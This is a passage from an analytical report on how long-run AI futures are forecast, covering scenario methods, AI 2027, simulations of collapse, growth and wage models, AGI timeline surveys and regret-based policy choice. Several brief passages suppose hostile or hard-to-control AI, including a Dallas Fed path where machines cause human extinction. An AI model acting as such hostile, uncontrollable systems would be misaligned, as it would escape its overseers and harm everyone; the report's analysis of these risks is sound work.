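The team also checked answers in groups of three, which can reveal contradictions that pairs miss. For example, one developer might be at least a year ahead of all its rivals, and the leading American developer might be less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The think tank assumed that these could not both be true without an international agreement on AI, when individual companies lead the field. Under an agreement, both could be true if the leader were an international project. Checking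 only pairs would mean allowing the impossible combination or rejecting the possible one. Haqq-Misra and colleagues relied on pairs at this stage, so their method could make either mistake.

The think tank considered relevance to policy as well as consistency. It dropped futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse. It did not think them unlikely, but misuse seemed more relevant. As with the oligarchic S9, a future's absence from the set is therefore no evidence against it.

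About 20 outside experts then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long stand-off was also plausible, so that scenario now has both endings. Such criticism is valuable for scenarios about the next few years because experts know the companies and governments involved, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the institutions of the year 3000.

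Events can also test scenarios quickly when the horizon is short. In the main version of Plateau, AI progress has stalled by late 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. The think tank gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so the finding does not refute a forecast, but readers can now give Plateau less attention.

### A single storyline

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, uses almost the opposite method. It follows one fictional AI company in detail as its systems take over more of the company's research, and branches only near the end, into a race ending and a slowdown ending. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wrote a similar storyline in 2021, *What 2026 looks like*.

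Writers who present a scenario as a continuous story have to explain how each event leads to the next. If the story includes superintelligence, they have to decide who built it, how many chips it took, and what the government knew at the time. Other people can then criticise or reuse the individual steps. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, compared its own figures with *AI 2027*'s estimate that the computing power used for the leading company's largest training runs would grow 3.4-fold a year.

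Adding detail to a storyline makes it more convincing but less probable. If a storyline has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. A thousand-year storyline with one step a year, each with a 99% chance of following from the last, has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Storylines are therefore best suited to the start of a singularity, where the order of events over a few years could decide the outcome. Morphological analysis is better for describing distant worlds, but it doesn't show how they would come about.

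### Workshops and role-play

All these methods leave the decisions to the people writing the scenarios. In a role-play, participants instead take opposing parts and respond to one another, so events can surprise even the organisers. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys many ways of imagining the future of AI and concludes that realistic role-play informed by data deserves more attention. This conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act for governments and AI companies.

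Role-play is good at revealing how plans interact. A treaty that looks sensible in a written scenario may collapse when a player sees an advantage in breaking it. But Avin warns that the result depends heavily on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill, and that gaps in the group's knowledge can derail the discussion. A different group might also reach a different ending, so organisers would need to run a game many times to learn which outcomes were typical.

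Avin also describes pressures on fiction that could affect worldbuilding. Writers have to entertain, which favours extremes, and they tend to give AI a body because robots are easier to picture than software. One remedy is to imagine ordinary things. The Blue Marble Space Institute of Science's *Frequently asked questions* invites the public to create objects from the ten scenarios, and suggests a letter from a town council or a company's audit report. Writing an audit report from S5, for example, would require deciding what companies do in a world without scarcity.

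Role-play becomes harder as the horizon lengthens, because players need to understand what their characters want. An experienced diplomat can plausibly play a foreign minister in 2030, but nobody knows how to play one of S9's artificial minds or a person who has been alive for 600 years.

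## What do simulations of these futures show?

Researchers simulate a scenario by turning its story into rules and numbers, which a computer uses to calculate what happens year by year. They can then change one number to see how much the outcome depends on it. One study covers a thousand years of collapse and recovery in the ten worlds that Haqq-Misra and colleagues built. Economists have modelled a much shorter period, the decades in which machines might take over most work.

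### Collapse and recovery over a thousand years

Celia Blanco, an astrobiology researcher, worked with Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis to run each of the ten scenarios 200 times. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, a civilisation starts with a technology level of 1 and a stock of resources. Each year the technology level rises and the stock falls by fixed amounts, and there is a fixed chance of a disaster.

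The civilisation collapses if a disaster strikes or the stock runs out. It loses some of its technology and neither grows nor uses resources for several decades. Then it starts again with part of its original stock, and the cycle can repeat until year 1,000.

| | Transhumanism (S5) | Deus Ex Machina (S9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | |
| Yearly rise in technology | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| Original stock of resources | 2,500 | 900 |
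| Resources used each year | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 0.05% | 0 |
| Length of dormancy | 20 years | 70 years |
| Share of the stock available afterwards | 80% | 35% |
| **Results** | | |
| Runs without a collapse | About two thirds | None |
| Share of the time active | 99% | 91% |

Deus Ex Machina first collapsed at about year 689 on average. The runs differ partly because the researchers varied most inputs slightly (the original stock by about 5%), but they kept the chance of a disaster the same in every run.

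Of the other scenarios, Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed, and the remaining six always did. Big Brother is Watching collapsed about ten times per run, and Living with the Land was active only 38% of the time.

The simulation results follow almost directly from the inputs, so they are weak evidence that enhancing people is safer than building machines that can operate without them.

### Checking the results by hand

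In Transhumanism, the stock would last 2,500/0.1 = 25,000 years, so only a disaster can cause a collapse. The chance of avoiding a disaster for 1,000 years is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. The share of simulated runs that did so was slightly higher, but a gap of that size is normal with only 200 runs. Runs average about 0.5 disasters, and each leaves the civilisation dormant for 20 years. It is therefore dormant for about 10 years in 1,000, which gives the 99% figure.

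Deus Ex Machina has no random disasters. Its stock lasts 900/1.3 = 692 years, and the first collapse comes almost exactly then. The civilisation lies dormant until year 762, restarts with 315 units and runs out again in about year 1,004. This is so close to the end of the simulation that, in about half the runs, small variations make the second collapse happen before the simulation ends. The reported average is about 1.5 collapses per run.

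What happens to the machines therefore depends on the initial stock of resources, 900, and the amount used each year, 1.3. The original scenario had effectively unlimited resources, but Blanco and her co-authors limited them to represent the heavy demands of rapid expansion. If they had set yearly use at 0.8, the stock would have lasted 1,125 years, and most runs would have had no collapse. Golden Age and Out of Eden cannot collapse because they use no resources and face no disasters.

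The paper concludes that a civilisation's long-term fate is "less a matter of luck than of design". Yet in the Transhumanism scenario, luck alone separates the runs that collapse from those that do not. Political design matters in the model largely because the researchers assumed it would. For example, they let most of the democratic scenarios recover more of their resources than the autocratic one. They state that these inputs are "not based on empirical observation" and present them as consistent assumptions for exploring contrasting futures.

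### Technology without consequences

Technology in the model rises in a straight line because the exponent k in the growth equation is 0, which means the present level of technology has no effect on the speed of progress. Without a collapse, technology would rise over a thousand years from 1 to 1.3 in Transhumanism and from 1 to 2.1 in Deus Ex Machina. Living with the Land, where people subsist with simple tools, has a growth rate 20 times that of Transhumanism. This model cannot represent a singularity, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss breakthroughs such as AGI.

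Technology affects nothing else in the model. It does not enlarge the stock of resources, reduce consumption or change the chance of a disaster. A civilisation with superintelligence would have the same prospects as one with stone axes if their other inputs matched. The researchers recognise that asteroid mining or nuclear fusion would make more resources available. Leaving this out matters most for Deus Ex Machina, where machines spread through the solar system and still exhaust a fixed stock.

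The model also has no absorbing state, such as extinction, that a civilisation never leaves once it enters. Every collapse in the model ends in recovery, although Baum and colleagues put the chance of survivors regaining industry at only about even. If half the disasters in the Transhumanism scenario were permanent, about 22% of runs would end for good before year 1,000, and the average share of time that civilisation is active would fall from 99% to about 88%.

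### Which inputs matter most?

The simulation is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. The researchers changed four inputs, one at a time, in the seven scenarios that always collapsed. The yearly use of resources and the share of resources available after a collapse usually made the most difference. The exception was Sword of Damocles, which has a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, or about one disaster every 200 years.

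Simple arithmetic explains the usual result. After a collapse, the next active period lasts

recovered share × original stock / yearly use

In Living with the Land, the active period lasts 0.10 × 600/2.5 = 24 years, followed by another century of dormancy. Doubling the recovered share or halving yearly use would extend the active period to 48 years.

This gives some support to the paper's practical suggestions, such as seed banks, guides to rebuilding industry, and recycling. It does not show how much they would help, because nobody knows the real values. The ranking also depends on the ranges tested. Yearly use varied 25-fold, while the chance of a disaster never exceeded 0.5%.

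Small changes near a threshold can have large effects. In Ouroboros, recovering 15% of the stock or less leads to three collapses, 20 to 50% leads to two, and 60% leads to one. But some thresholds exist only because the simulation stops at year 1,000. Deus Ex Machina avoids collapse if it uses less than 0.9 units a year, but in a 2,000-year simulation the limit would be 0.45.

### Wages on the way to AGI

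Economic models are better suited to a singularity because they let machines affect growth. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine would need to do them. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, while the rest still require people.

Their four scenarios differ in how many difficult tasks there are:

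| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many very soon, but never all of them | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

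Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and eventually by 18% in both AGI scenarios. At 18%, the economy would double roughly every four years. This figure also follows from the inputs. Once machines can do everything, the long-run growth rate is

(output per unit of capital − discount rate − depreciation) / risk aversion

which is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.18. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8%. The date of AGI affects when fast growth begins but not how fast it eventually becomes.

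Wages collapse because a worker whom a machine can replace earns no more than the machine would. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls by nearly two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5. The average person still gets richer because the model has a single representative household, which owns all the machines. For the same reason, the model cannot show what happens to people who own no machines.

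Faster automation does not always mean lower wages. If some human tasks always remain, Korinek and Suh's formulas give these long-run results:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None |

Up to 9%, automation raises wages because plentiful machine output makes the remaining human work more valuable. Beyond that, investment in machines cannot keep up, and displaced workers crowd into the shrinking number of tasks that only people can do. Wages therefore depend mostly on how many difficult tasks there are and how quickly machines become able to do them.

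Adding a factor the basic model omits can reverse its result. If production also needs a fixed supply of minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and the economy eventually stagnates. If machines also automate research, output and wages both approach infinity shortly after year ten. Only this version has a mathematical singularity, and the wage collapse gives way to a wage explosion. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely in reality, but they do not combine them in one model.

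### The Dallas Fed's chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), by Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, shows four possible paths for US output per person up to 2050. The first continues the growth of about 1.9% a year since 1870, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In the third, a benign singularity ends scarcity and output shoots upwards. In the fourth, hostile machines cause human extinction and output falls to zero.

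The chart is more an illustration than a simulation. Wynne and Derr call the singularity and extinction lines hypothetical and describe no model behind them. They see little evidence for giving either scenario much weight, and they do not project wages.

Their preferred path depends almost entirely on the 0.3 points, which would make output per person about 3% higher by the end of the decade. That figure is the low end of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs. Their median of 1.5 points would raise the gain to about 16%, and the top of their range, 3 points, would raise it to about 34%. The chart is useful for showing how far apart the views are, but not for choosing between them.

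### Models that include computing power

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) links AI development to the whole economy. Investment pays for chips and research, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. It calculates the investments that would be best for society rather than those that competing companies would make, and it leaves out wages, prices and interest rates.

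Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, uncertain investors, and workers who cannot change tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

These results are hard to reconcile with recent history. The model's standard settings imply $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and 23% growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that growth figure extremely unlikely and do not fully understand why the investment figure is so far from actual investment. They still see the results as evidence that a large acceleration is plausible. That is reasonable as a claim about direction, since growth still accelerated when obstacles were added to the model, but the model's dates deserve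 little confidence.

GATE also excludes a mathematical singularity by design. It holds productivity outside AI constant, partly because automating research in general could make output grow without limit, which would be difficult for its method to handle. In the *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) model, by contrast, data and capital accumulate together, automation spreads, and output becomes infinite in finite time.

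### Bottlenecks and the last few tasks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are less optimistic about growth. They estimated how automation had contributed to American growth since 1950 and extended the process into the future. In a preliminary draft from March, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy improves as computing has, income can become infinite, but not until about 2060.

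As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, much depends on how far tasks can replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and if it is below 1, the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if machines did all cognitive work, worth a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. If s is the share of the economy affected and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

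(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies this formula to the elasticities in three of the models. The comparison is rough because the models define tasks differently.

| Elasticity | Model that uses it | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 19% |
| 0.5 | Korinek and Suh | 50% |
| About 0.6 | *GATE* | About 85% |
| 1 | None of the three | Unlimited |

A modest change in one uncertain number thus more than quadruples the gain. Speed also matters. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because automation may come earlier than that scenario allows.

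Over a longer period, the outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes and the owners of capital receive all income. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to a low rate and nearly all income goes to workers, because their work is the only thing still scarce. Jones and Tonetti can fit both versions to the same history of automation since 1950, so we cannot tell from past data which is right.

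| Model | Growth | Wages | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 2% under business as usual, 18% after AGI | Rise under business as usual, collapse with AGI | How many difficult tasks remain for people |
| Wynne and Derr, preferred path | About 2.2% for a decade | Not modelled | The assumed boost to productivity |
| *GATE* | Above 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks | Not modelled | The computing power needed for automation, and how well tasks substitute |
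| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% by 2075, or infinite income by about 2060 | Workers' share of income can approach 0 or 100%, or stay steady | How well tasks substitute, and whether machines can do the last few |

### Disasters and enhanced people

Growth models usually assume that nothing goes badly wrong. RAND, for example, assumed that AI is safe and does what people want when it compared a world where AI only assists people with one where AI can replace them entirely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world. The median difference was 2.6 points, so some runs with very fast growth must have raised the average.

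Economic growth might also give no warning of a disaster. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's expectation that growth would stay at 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may make some dangers arrive sooner. An economy needs nearly all its essential tasks to improve before it can grow much faster, but an attacker needs to damage only one, such as the financial system.

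None of these economic models includes transhumanist enhancement, which could change their results. Jones and Tonetti assume that people become 0.5% more productive each year at the tasks they do. If some tasks always require people, long-run growth in output per person eventually falls to that rate. Drugs, implants or genetic changes that raised this productivity growth to 2% a year would make long-run growth four times as fast, even if machines were infinitely productive at everything else.

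## Can these futures be given probabilities, and what can be done without them?

Bostrom argues that the longer the period under consideration, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the human condition throughout. If each century carries some chance that humanity will die out or become posthuman, those chances add up. A future of endless collapse and recovery, or of permanent standstill, would require humanity to avoid both outcomes in every century. The argument doesn't depend on a particular date or technology.

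### A model with two exits

Extinction is an absorbing state, because a civilisation that enters it never leaves. Suppose the posthuman condition is also absorbing, and a civilisation has a 0.4% chance of becoming posthuman and a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year. The chance that neither happens in a given year is 99.5%, so the chance that neither happens for n years is 0.995^n.

| Years from now | Still in the human condition | Posthuman | Extinct |
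|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.6% | 31.5% | 7.9% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 50.6% | 12.7% |
| 500 | 8.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 79.5% | 19.9% |
| Eventually | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The final split depends only on the ratio of the two yearly chances: 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. Their sum determines how soon humanity leaves the human condition. If both chances were a tenth as large, the final split would be the same, but humanity would have a 61% chance of still being in the human condition after 1,000 years. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a claim about what happens eventually, but whether that takes 200 years or 20,000 depends on yearly chances that nobody has measured.

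Published estimates of extinction risk differ widely. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave it at least a 50% chance of failing to survive this century. Spread evenly over the years, Leslie's figure is about 0.07% a year and Rees's at least 0.7%. Bostrom also suspects a publication bias, since people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

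The past is little help in estimating these probabilities. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, and if the risk of extinction had been a constant 0.1% a year, the odds of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 10^87. A risk that high would therefore have to come from recent or future dangers, such as engineered viruses or superintelligent machines, which have almost no track record.

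### Two ways out of the argument

A civilisation could stay in the human condition forever, but only if its yearly chance of leaving fell fast enough for the chances over all future years to add up to a finite total. Suppose the chance starts at 0.5% and falls by 1% of its value each year. The total is then 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, and the chance of never leaving is about 61%.

A slower decline in the yearly chance of leaving the human condition only delays the exit. If that chance falls to half its starting value after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on, the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. The chance of still being in the human condition is then 30% after 1,000 years and 10% after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

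The rapid decline would need a cause. For a plateau, the cause might be Bostrom's very stable political system, whereas a civilisation that keeps collapsing takes a new risk with each cycle. But such a system would have to keep becoming harder to overthrow, faster than new ways of overthrowing it emerged. That seems possible for a few centuries but hard to believe for a hundred thousand years.

The other way out is for posthuman societies to revert to the human condition. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, and the other numbers stay the same. After 1,000 years, the chance of being in the human condition is about 13% instead of 0.7%. The chance of being posthuman is 59%, and the chance of extinction rises to 28%, because every return exposes people to the old risk again. By year 10,000, the chance of extinction reaches 85%. Extinction is now the only permanent outcome,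 so the model eventually reaches it with certainty.

The model could end differently if the chances of reversion and extinction also fell, as Bostrom thinks they might once superintelligence and space colonies exist. He adds that any technology that was going to destroy civilisation might already have done so by then. These are reasons to think of the next few centuries as a critical period, but they don't establish the probabilities.

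### What forecasters are actually forecasting

Most published probabilities are about when AI will reach some level of ability, which is a much narrower question than the fate of civilisation. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a poll, held between 20 April and 11 May, of a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast whether, and in which year, more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that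 such a system existed, so they forecast its arrival only indirectly.

The median expert gave this an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 80% × 50% = 40%, rather than even odds, which come in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. Asking about the panel's future agreement can also cause misunderstanding. According to readers' comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error over this kind of framing.

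Other surveys show even larger effects of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap is reasonable, because employers also have to adopt the machines. But the report adds that changing the framing while keeping the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

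Combining individual answers into one curve requires further decisions. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents give only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. If one researcher is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is sure that it will arrive in 2100, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, whereas averaging their dates gives 2065 and no chance by 2050.

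### Forecasts for 2027 and 2040

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects much earlier dates. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

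In the first forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they call for one. Someone who expects governments to intervene could therefore accept the forecast and still think 2027 unlikely.

They support the date with several methods. Simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their own model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic, gives a median of February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use data from or about Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had under a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. They have not settled on an explanation for that low estimate.

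Their dates have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved theirs later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Forecasters should revise their dates when they see new evidence, but shifts this large suggest that the current dates could easily change again.

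Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen much the same evidence but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about how far the software feedback loop would go before it stalled.

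| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 if it happens |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; median year 2047 if it happens |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone beat the best human researchers alone | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
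| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | A software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median year 2040 |

The institute's panel, Lifland and colleagues, and Erdil are predicting different events, so the spread of dates exaggerates their disagreement. Some of the disagreement is real, though. Erdil and Kokotajlo gave probabilities for the same feedback loop that differed by a factor of at least two and a half.

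### How good are the forecasters?

Bostrom noticed that predicted dates for the singularity had receded by about one year per year. Good expected it in 1965 to come before 2000, Vinge in 1993 before 2023, and Kurzweil in 2005 by 2045. Each put it 30 to 40 years ahead, near the end of a typical career, when a failed prediction might do little harm to the forecaster's reputation. The median answer in an expert survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), was similarly distant, with even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

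That pattern no longer holds. The expert panel's median of 2050 is 24 years away, and the AI Futures Project's date is next year. Sarma and colleagues find that the dates forecast by surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, but they warn that the field has hardly any resolved forecasts by which to judge its methods.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores some of the forecasts that can be checked, covering about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

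| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
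| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most but gave the last of these only a 7% chance by December 2027. One of his explanations, which applies to many forecasts, is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued.

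The errors are real, but they are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue will all exceed their forecasts, so a long list of misses may reflect one surprise. The same forecasters were more accurate about AI's effects on the economy than about its capabilities. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

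The most detailed public scenario, *AI 2027*, came closer than most. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up the whole of 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, by Todd's account, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

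None of this tests whether anyone can foresee the year 2500. Good 18-month forecasts rely on trends that persist for 18 months, and a forecaster's record of predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence that they can predict whether a posthuman society would last.

### From a capable machine to a long-run future

Forecasting what AI will be able to do is only the first step in forecasting its long-run effects. Those also depend on whether employers and governments use it, whether its use changes how people live, and whether the change lasts. Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, AGI could arrive in 2030 and life in 2040 could still be recognisably ordinary.

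The expert panel did answer one question about effects, which used the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. For AI in 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters' figures were almost the same. The 11% is probably the nearest thing in these surveys to an expert probability of a singularity by 2040, but a slow change could also eventually reach level 10, and the scale measures the size of effects, not whether they are good or bad.

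In the model with two exits, an earlier date for advanced AI changes the long-run odds only if AI affects one exit more than the other. If AI made both exits ten times as likely each year, at 4% for posthumanity and 1% for extinction, half of all possible histories would leave the human condition within about 14 years instead of 138, but the final split would still be 80% posthumanity and 20% extinction. Forecasts of AI capability contain no information about whether AI would affect one exit more than the other.

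Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also leave out most of the transhumanist future. A person could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 and still have no idea whether anyone will live to 500, whether uploading will work, or whether people will want it.

### Why detail persuades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1982 that even professional forecasters can judge a more detailed scenario to be more probable than a simpler one. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The second scenario cannot be more probable than the first, because whenever it happens, the first happens too. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%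 for both events. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

The same thing can happen with a story about the long-run future. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best experts by 2060 | 60% | 60% |
| An intelligence explosion follows | 30% | 18% |
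| Humanity survives it | 70% | 13% |
| Uploading works within a century | 40% | 5% |
| Most people choose to upload | 25% | 1.3% |

Because each step explains the next, the full story reads better than the first line alone, but it is about 48 times less likely.

Detail can, however, reasonably raise someone's estimate of the broader event. An analyst who had not thought of Poland learned of a new route to a diplomatic break, and should perhaps have raised the probability of a break by any route. The steps in a good storyline also tend to succeed or fail together. If AI research does accelerate, many later events in *AI 2027* become likelier at once, so multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were unrelated would make the scenario look less likely than it is. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) were fairly careful, describing their storyline as one of many possible futures and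 later clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, while their median estimates were somewhat later.

Counting cases also helps people avoid the mistake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about two thirds of people made it when they estimated percentages of a group of men, but only about a quarter did when they estimated how many out of 100 men. A reader of scenarios can likewise imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many contain a singularity, then how many of those also contain billions of uploads.

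### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Governments and companies have to act before anyone settles these disagreements. Sarma and colleagues compare the problem to military planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without waiting for a consensus on its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for a single date. They also point out that a bare forecast is often useless for decisions, because a minister who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it 10%.

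Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also of RAND, developed a formal version of this approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In their method, robust decision making, analysts start with candidate policies instead of first agreeing on probabilities and then finding the best policy. They run each policy through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, revise it to cope with them, and test it again. A robust policy does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none of them.

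Their example was economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Policies fixed in advance did badly in some futures, even if they looked sensible in others. An adaptive policy, which set near-term targets and relaxed them if they proved too expensive, did better across the range of futures.

This works well where a computer model captures the important connections. No such model exists for the futures considered here. In the simulation of ten worlds, for instance, technology affects nothing. Analysts would have to vary the model's structure as well as its numbers, and any assumption shared by every version would go untested.

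### A small regret table

Analysts often compare policies by regret. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Under the minimax regret rule, analysts choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The rule requires scores for the outcomes but no probabilities.

The table compares three policies in four futures. Each cell has an invented score from 0 to 100 for how well things turn out, with the regret in brackets.

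| Policy | AI levels off | Medicine transforms people first | AI advances fast and is easy to control | AI advances fast and is hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press ahead with AI | 60 (0) | 70 (5) | 100 (0) | 0 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare, and slow down on warning | 55 (5) | 75 (0) | 75 (25) | 45 (25) | 25 |
| Halt advanced AI | 40 (20) | 60 (15) | 40 (60) | 70 (0) | 60 |

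Preparing wins clearly. But the answer changes with the list of futures:

| Futures on the list | Press ahead | Prepare | Halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 70 | 25 | 60 | Prepare |
| Without "hard to control" | 5 | 25 | 60 | Press ahead |
| Without "easy to control" | 70 | 25 | 20 | Halt |
| All four, plus an asteroid | 70 | 80 | 80 | Press ahead |

In the last row, an asteroid is approaching, and only a superintelligence built very soon could deflect it. Pressing ahead scores 90 in that future, and the other policies score 10. This future is extremely unlikely, but minimax regret gives it as much weight as any other future, and including it reverses the choice of policy.

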